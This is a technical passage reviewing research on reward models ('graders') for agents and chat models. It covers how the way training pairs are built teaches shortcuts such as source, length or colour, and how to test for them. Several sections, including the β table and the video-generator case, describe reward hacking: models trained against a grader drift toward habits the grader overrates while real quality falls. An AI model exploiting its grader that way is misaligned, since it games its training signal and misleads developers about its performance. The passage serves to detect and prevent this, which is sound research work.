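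Training still helped on the human-labelled runs. After training, the smaller grader, with 9 billion parameters, caught 86.0% of failed runs, up from 59.9%, but accepted 86.6% of successful runs, down from 98.9%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, rose from 79.4% to 86.3%. On a subset of 284 hard cases, it rose from 55.9% to 61.9%. A larger grader gained 2.1 points on the full benchmark and 4.0 on the hard cases.

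Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that on three benchmarks from other groups, the trained graders caught more failures, but their balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. On these benchmarks, training had mostly made the graders stricter rather than better at telling good runs from bad ones. The test would also not detect whether graders relied on the habits of particular agents, because the same four model families supplied runs for both training and the benchmark.

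### Changing only the rejected member

The experiment closest to a change of construction alone uses image captions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, froze a vision-language model and trained a single scoring layer on top of it. The chosen caption always came from a large public collection, while the source of the rejected one varied:

- When a model wrote the rejected caption for the same image, the grader scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%.
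- When the rejected caption belonged to another image, the grader reached 99% on its training pairs but did worse than the untrained model on the benchmark.
- When the rejected caption was mostly a lightly edited copy, with a red fence turned blue, for example, the grader improved. With a base model of 4 billion parameters, its accuracy on a second benchmark rose from 52.5% to 68.0%.

Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the 36% to everything that distinguishes human captions from a model's, including author, length and style. They also prove a result that explains why a grader would learn all of it. If the builder draws the chosen and rejected responses independently for each request x, and nothing limits what the grader can learn, then the best score for a response y is, up to scale and a constant,

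r(x, y) = ln [ p(y | x, chosen) / p(y | x, rejected) ]

Here p(y | x, chosen) is how often the chosen source writes y for request x, and p(y | x, rejected) is how often the rejected source does. The formula has no term for quality, so if the reference author writes a certain tool call ten times as often as the sampled model does, that call scores 2.3 points more than a call both write equally often, whether or not it is correct. The formula doesn't exactly describe pairs whose rejected response is an edited copy of the chosen one, because the rejected response then depends on the chosen one.

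Even with edited captions, length remained a clue, because the edited caption was slightly shorter in about a third of the pairs. The effect depended on the base model. On a group of benchmark pairs where length gives away the answer, the grader built on a model with 2 billion parameters scored 99.8%, and one built on 8 billion parameters scored 18.7%. The two graders were trained on the same edits but learned opposite length preferences. A developer should therefore fill in each row of a train-by-test table with more than one base model.

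A single test score isn't enough either. Two graders trained on different quarters of the edits scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the first benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the second benchmark's questions about invented details.

### Reversing the cue on purpose

Robotics offers a direct test of reversed pairs. Tien and colleagues had shown that robot graders with high test accuracy could rely on shortcuts, but they had not planted one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, red for picking and pulling, blue for pushing and placing. At test time the researchers swapped the colours. The table gives accuracy for graders that saw images:

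| Task | Colours as in training | Swapped, trained on one task | Swapped, trained on all four | Swapped, trained on all four with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

The pulling grader was right every time until the colours changed, after which it was almost always wrong. Training on all four tasks helped, because red no longer always meant the right cube. But a grader could still use colour as a shortcut by learning that red is right for pulling and blue for pushing. This is similar to the merged tool-call collections, in which optional fields meant opposite things.

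The same colour swap reduced accuracy much less when the graders received numbers describing the scene instead of images. Graders trained on one task scored between 54.0% and 98.7% after the swap. Colour probably stands out more than size in an image, so the grader learns it first.

The researchers repeated the test with the background as the cue. For pushing, all preferred runs had a blue background and the rest had a grey one, and the colours were reversed for a second task. With the backgrounds swapped, ordinary graders scored 23.3% and 11.3% on the two tasks. The background is unrelated to the robot's performance and indicates only which batch a run came from, much as the order of arguments can indicate who wrote a tool call.

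The last column of the table shows the researchers' remedy, ReCouPLe. Each training pair comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Training splits the grader's internal representation of a run into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder, and pushes the grader to base its preference on the first part. In the version without images, reasons for just a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on swapped picking from 54.0% to 78.3%. Adding more pairs without this method barely helped.

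These results show how far a grader's accuracy can fall when a cue is perfectly reliable in training. The graders were small networks, and a language model that already understands the task may lose less accuracy. The reasons were also ideal, because they named exactly the feature that the test separated from colour.

Reversed pairs are harder to build for language-model agents because strong sources seldom make mistakes. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) solved a similar problem in *Nemotron-Cascade* when building training pairs for a chat grader. They wanted bad responses from a stronger model and good ones from a weaker model, so they had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic. The stronger model's answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original prompt, and the weaker model's answer to the original prompt became the chosen response. They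 had also tried telling strong models to make subtle errors, but that didn't work.

For a grader trained on pairs that set a stronger model's calls against a weaker model's, the same recipe could produce reversed test pairs, in which the weaker model's call is the correct one. Suppose the user wants a game for six. The stronger model receives a request for five and writes a call that is faultless except for the number. The weaker model receives the real request and correctly writes 6. A grader that favours the stronger model's style will prefer the wrong call.

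The rewrite should change only one detail of the request, so that the two requests stay similar, as in the swap test. A program should also run both calls, since the weaker model may get the real request wrong. The two models must be the ones whose outputs the grader was trained on. Wang, Lee and colleagues used two versions of DeepSeek-V3, whose outputs may be too similar to give a strong source cue.

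### A design that varies construction alone

No published test of action graders appears to hold the tasks fixed while changing how the pairs were made. For tool calls the design is fairly simple. The developer gives the reference author and the agent the same two requests, one for six players and one for five. A program confirms that each call sets the number requested. That yields four calls, and when the grader reads the request for six, they combine into four kinds of pair:

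| | Wrong call (5) by the reference author | Wrong call (5) by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Right call (6) by the reference author** | One source | As in training |
| **Right call (6) by the agent** | Reversed | One source |

The task and the mistake are the same in every cell, so neither the task domain nor the size of the error can explain a difference between cells. The labels are equally reliable across cells because the same program checks them all.

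Averaged over many requests, the cells also give rough estimates of how much source and quality affect the grader. The source estimate uses the same formula as the style estimate for RM-Bench, with pairs built as in training replacing the easy pairs and reversed pairs replacing the hard ones. The quality estimate is the log-odds of the grader's accuracy on one-source pairs. The invented grader scored 94% on pairs built as in training, 21% on reversed pairs and 67% on one-source pairs, so its source estimate is 2.0 and its quality estimate is only 0.7.

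Length needs a separate check. If the reference author fills in more optional fields, source and length change together, and the table can't show which one the grader follows. That doesn't matter much for a general test, since both are shortcuts. To separate the two, the developer can add default values to the agent's calls until the lengths match, then score the grader again.

To fill in the rows of the train-by-test table, the developer trains one grader on each construction, with the same training tasks, number of pairs and base model. The test tasks must be new to all the graders. A correction-against-failed row needs a third writer, who sees the agent's wrong call and repairs it. With 1,000 test pairs in a cell, the margin of error is at most about three points, compared with about nine for the 118 GTA pairs.

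The agent's natural mistakes should have their own column, because calls written for another request contain only one kind of error. The developer can sample the agent repeatedly on the same request and pair a verified right call with a verified wrong one. Some requests will produce no wrong calls, so this column will contain harder tasks than the others unless the developer limits every column to requests that produced at least one wrong call.

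An easier first check would be to break down accuracy on Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of Wang, Hu and colleagues, by how the rejected run was made. That would give three test columns, although the tasks may differ between them.

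## Do better test scores mean a better grader in use?

A grader's test accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well it picks among candidates, but a much poorer guide to what happens when a model is trained against that grader. Nearly all of the evidence comes from chat.

### Picking the best of several candidates

For agent actions, the main evidence is an experiment by Li, Yao and colleagues on GTA and BFCL, two of the benchmarks that supplied the pairs in ToolPRMBench. They tested different models as the grader in a best-of-eight search, where the grader picks from eight candidates. On both benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench brought larger gains. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the results worse. They call the correlation strong, but in the text they give neither a coefficient nor the number of models compared.

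A grader has to be systematically wrong to do worse than a single sample. Suppose each of the eight candidate calls independently has a 60% chance of being right. A grader that picks at random succeeds 60% of the time, the same as taking a single sample. A perfect grader fails only if all eight calls are wrong, so it succeeds 99.9% of the time. A grader that always ranks wrong calls above right ones succeeds only if all eight are right, which happens 1.7% of the time.

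GPT-5 was one of the 14 models out of 17 that scored below 50% on BFCL's pairs. Knowing whether GPT-5 improved or worsened results in the search would help settle the doubt about those pairs' labels, because an agent's success doesn't depend on the labels. The search used the same tools as the pairs, so the correlation may not hold for other tools.

There is much more evidence on chat graders. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge. They then had 113 graders pick the best response to each prompt. Graders' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their picks did on the seven tests. Scores on the benchmark's factual accuracy questions were the best predictor overall, and scores on its maths questions were especially good at predicting results in maths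 and coding.

A single model wrote all 16 candidates, so the graders gained nothing by recognising which model wrote each one. A grader that owed its benchmark score to recognising models would have done worse at selection than its score predicted, so the high correlation is some evidence that few graders relied on this. But the correlation could also be high if all the graders relied on recognising models to a similar degree. The graders also ranged widely in quality, and the correlation among only the good ones would probably be lower.

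### Training against a grader

Liu, Yao and colleagues used only four graders to measure how RM-Bench scores correlate with the results of reinforcement learning. Each grader was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset and supplied the reward for training one chat model. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the chat models' results in maths, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench.

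Those p-values fit a calculation with 12 data points, presumably four graders in three subjects. But three results from the same grader aren't independent, and with only four points a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Liu, Yao and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for coding, which could have affected the result. In a separate comparison of the same graders, chat models trained with graders that had higher hard accuracy in chat tended to lose less when an evaluation controlled for length and formatting. This suggests that a chat model can pick up its grader's preference for style, though four graders are too few to establish it.

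Malik and colleagues used 17 graders to train copies of one chat model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Graders with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse models. But graders that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on that benchmark produced similarly good models, about level with one trained directly on the same kind of preference data, which averaged 60.3 on the nine tests.

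Some graders with top benchmark scores hardly helped at all, mainly because they started from a different model than the chat model being trained. This mismatch hurt results even when both models descended from the same base model. Training the grader on a different set of prompts also lowered the results. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring grader instead of using the grader itself. They report the best checkpoint for each grader, so a chat model that improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit its grader would still score well.

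Selection and training place different demands on a grader. In selection, a grader's mistakes matter only if they affect candidates the agent already produces. Training shifts what the agent produces towards whatever the grader overrates.

In the toy case, a call with the reference author's habit scores 2.94 more than an equally good call without it. If 1% of the agent's calls have the habit, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight candidates has it, so the habit can affect at most that share of the picks. With 64 candidates, the limit rises to 47%.

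Reinforcement learning commonly maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from where it started. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the habit is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, its odds are multiplied by e^(2.94/β):

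| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of calls with the habit after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 361 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 130,321 | 99.9% |

None of these changes improves the calls. An accuracy test on pairs of the agent's original calls would barely detect the problem, because only 2% of the pairs would contain one call with the habit and one without.

This also happens in practice. It happened with the robot arms Tien and colleagues trained, and Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *CORE* when they trained a video generator against a fixed grader. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of clips with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28% and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. After 500 steps, the grader scored generated clips above real ones. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because two of the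 paper's tables give different figures for the clips at step 500.

### Adding responses from other prompts

If a shortcut comes from the training pairs, changing those pairs should weaken it. An early attempt, by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, borrowed responses from other prompts. For each prompt, they took its own chosen and rejected responses and added both responses from two other prompts chosen at random. This gives 14 new comparisons:

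- In eight of them, a response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
- In the other six, two borrowed responses tie.

In the new comparisons, every response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. A grader therefore can't predict the winner from length, formatting or any other feature of the response alone, but it can from how well the response fits the prompt. To save computation, Liu, Xiong and colleagues took a random half of the new comparisons and kept those that an ordinary grader did poorly on. This increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

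Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat pairs (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%). Accuracy on reasoning, which covers maths and code, fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. That drop is a concern for action graders, since a tool call resembles code more than chat.

The new grader also did better in use, but how much better depends on the measure. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used each grader to label training data for a chat model, then had a language model compare the chat model's answers with GPT-4's. Switching to the new grader raised the chat model's win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% when adjusted for answer length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment. It also made the answers 29% shorter. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depends on treating the judge's preference for longer answers as a bias.

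In a cleaner test, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. When selecting the best of 8 or 64 responses, the grader trained with borrowed responses picked ones with this phrase less often than the ordinary grader did.

The original pairs remain in the training data, so the method doesn't remove a shortcut completely. A grader could learn to prefer the response that fits the prompt and, when both fit, to prefer the longer one. The borrowed responses wouldn't correct this, because they rarely fit the prompt. The case where both fit matters most for agents, because two candidate actions for the same step usually both fit the task.

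### Giving some pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but give less weight to those whose ranking depends on style. A script prepares several versions of each chosen response, for example without headings, repeated sentences or overconfident phrases, while trying to preserve the content. During training, the researchers compare the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses before and after each edit:

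s = average |gap before − gap after| + μ × share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

μ is a constant that sets the penalty for a reversal. If the only edit is removing the headings, and this reduces the gap from 1.2 to 0.8, then s is 0.4 and the pair's loss gets 60% of its usual weight.

The weights have to change as the grader learns. When the researchers calculated them once, before training, hard accuracy on RM-Bench was lower than an ordinary grader's (38.5% against 41.3%). They suggest the grader hadn't yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to detect. Adding the edited responses as extra training pairs worked slightly worse than using them only to set the weights.

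Wang, Donoway and Murfet chose their weights by working backwards from RM-Bench:

1. They trained an ordinary grader, then sampled slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the training data.
2. For each training pair, they measured how its loss varied across these versions together with the loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs.
3. They calculated the weights that should raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss.
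4. They retrained the grader with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

The quantity in step 2 is called a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark pairs, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

If versions with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on hard pairs, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that training pair more weight should lower the loss on hard pairs. The researchers also tried a finer target, with separate losses for easy, normal and hard pairs in each of five subject areas.

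The table shows the results of both methods. Substance and style are the same rough log-odds estimates as in the earlier comparison of RM-Bench scores:

| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance | Style | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 1.07 | 1.35 | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 1.28 | 1.16 | 66.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 1.19 | 1.12 | 67.9% |
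| Qwen3 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 1.27 | 1.03 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.88 | 1.13 | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities with the finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 73.1% |

DynaCF made the graders slightly better at judging substance and slightly less dependent on style, with almost no loss of easy accuracy. Its results don't include a measure of random variation, but hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five runs of the ordinary Gemma grader, so DynaCF's gains of 8.7 and 4.6 points are probably real. The 0.1-point gain on RewardBench 2 could easily be noise.

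The simpler susceptibility target reduced the estimate for style by two-thirds, but the effect varied widely by subject. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% in code.

In chat, accuracy on easy pairs fell to 65.5%, so the gap between easy and hard pairs disappeared. But accuracy on normal pairs, where the styles match, was 74.3%. If style had stopped mattering, all three figures should have been about the same. The retrained grader may favor the elaborate response for some prompts and the plain one for others, so that the two biases cancel out when easy and hard pairs are compared.

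The largest loss was on requests that sound alarming but are harmless, where easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs to about a quarter of normal, even though the longer response really was better. Restoring their normal influence cut the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on hard pairs. If a developer corrected an action grader's preference for long runs in the same crude way, the grader might learn to favour agents that give up early.

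Neither method has results for action graders, and neither set of experiments used the retrained graders for selection or reinforcement learning.

### When new pairs bring a new shortcut

Retraining a grader on fresh samples can stop a model from exploiting the grader's old mistakes, but the new pairs may contain their own shortcut. Su and colleagues repeatedly retrained their video grader on pairs that set the generator's latest clips against good real clips, with the real clip always marked as better. They point out that a grader trained only on such pairs can learn to recognise real footage without learning what makes a clip good. The same could happen to a grader trained on pairs of reference and sampled tool calls.

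Their remedy was to add real clips labelled as poor, such as ones with little or unstable motion. The loss for the grader became

−ln sigmoid(r(good real) − r(generated)) − 0.5 ln sigmoid(r(good real) − r(poor real))

In the second term both clips are real, so recognising real footage doesn't help. For tool calls, the equivalent would be to pair a right call with a wrong call by the same reference author.

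The full method, which also changed how the generator learned, kept the share of clips with noticeable motion at 87%. The average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, though image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4. The gain in the average is uncertain, because two other runs with the same kind of generator training averaged 81.0 and 81.4. None of the runs appears to leave out the poor real clips, so we can't tell from the experiments how much those clips helped.

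### Keeping one construction out of training

A grader trained on pairs made with one kind of edit may do well on a test made with the same kind of edit without having become better at judging quality. The susceptibility method has a version of this problem because Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the improvement, as they acknowledge. They used RewardBench 2 as a separate check, but they had also consulted it when choosing their settings.

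The finer of their two targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points, while the simpler one lowered it by 0.4. On RewardBench 2, the finer target lowered the score by 4.3 points and the simpler one by only 1.4. A developer who looked only at RM-Bench would have chosen the grader that did worse on RewardBench 2.

DynaCF has a milder version of the problem. It doesn't train on RM-Bench, but its edits change length and formatting, the features that RM-Bench varies. It raised overall scores on RM-Bench by 4.1 and 2.0 points for the two model sizes, compared with 2.6 and 0.1 points on RewardBench 2.

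The remedy is to keep at least one pair construction out of training and use it only for the final test. What to hold out depends on how the developer changed the training data:

| Change to training | Test that no longer gives independent evidence | Pairs to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Add actions from other tasks | Swap test | Right and wrong calls by one agent for the same request |
| Give less weight to pairs that are sensitive to formatting | Style test with the same formatting edits | Calls that differ in argument order |
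| Insert errors with a script | Errors inserted by the same script | The agent's own mistakes, checked by a program |
| Choose weights to improve a benchmark | That benchmark | Pairs from a benchmark that played no part in any choice |

Two scripts can make different edits and still construct pairs in the same way. If both lower numbers, they leave the same trace, even if one edits game bookings and the other refunds. The developer also shouldn't use the held-out pairs to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because that would partly fit the grader to them.

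In the experiment with inserted errors by Li, Yao and colleagues, the training helped less on ToolTalk than on GTA. A test made only of more inserted errors might not have shown the size of this difference.

Testing the grader on pairs built in a way it wasn't trained on still measures only its accuracy on pairs. If the grader will choose among candidates, the developer should also run a best-of-eight search on new tasks and check the outcomes with a program. If the grader will supply reward, a short training run is more informative. The developer can plot the grader's average score against the agent's verified success rate. If the score keeps rising while success falls, the agent has found something the grader overrates, and the best place to look for it is in the failed runs with the highest scores.
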